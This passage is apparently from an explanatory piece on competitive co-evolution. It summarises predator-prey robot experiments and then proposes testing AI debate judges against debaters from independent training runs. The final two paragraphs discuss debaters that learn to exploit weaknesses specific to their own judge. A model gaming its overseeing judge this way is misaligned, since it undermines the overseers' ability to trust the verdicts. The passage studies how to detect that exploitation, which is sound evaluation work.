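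The ordinary method produced no lasting progress, even against opponents from its own runs. On the same kind of test, the other two methods looked similar to each other. Progress lasted until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey with the main method, and until about 90,000 and 110,000 with the simplified one. But when robots from different experiments competed, the main method's predators caught the simplified method's prey more easily than prey from their own method, and the main method's prey also escaped the simplified method's predators more easily. The main method had therefore produced tougher predators and prey, which the duration of progress didn't show.

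*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) extends the comparison to four methods with ten runs each, and pairs all 40 champion predators with all 40 champion prey. Two of the best predators scored at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 29 of the 30 prey from the other three methods. But another generally effective predator from the same method failed against one prey whose movements left the predator spinning on the spot. A good average against independent opponents can hide a complete failure against one of them, so the worst result is worth reporting too.

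Suppose a developer has five training runs. The developer can test the early and late judges from the first run on the final debaters from the other four. With 500 questions per debater, that takes 4,000 verdicts and no further training. Neither judge influenced those debaters, so the comparison is fairer than one using debaters from the judges' own run. If the late judge is much less accurate on its own run's final debater than on the other four, that debater probably exploits weaknesses specific to this judge, although it may just be a stronger debater.

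The independent debaters learned to persuade other judges, though, so they may never try the tactics that would work best on this one. They also usually share a base model and training questions, so they are less varied than you might expect from their number. A developer could use them to test every saved judge, and train fresh adversaries only against the few judges whose results matter most.
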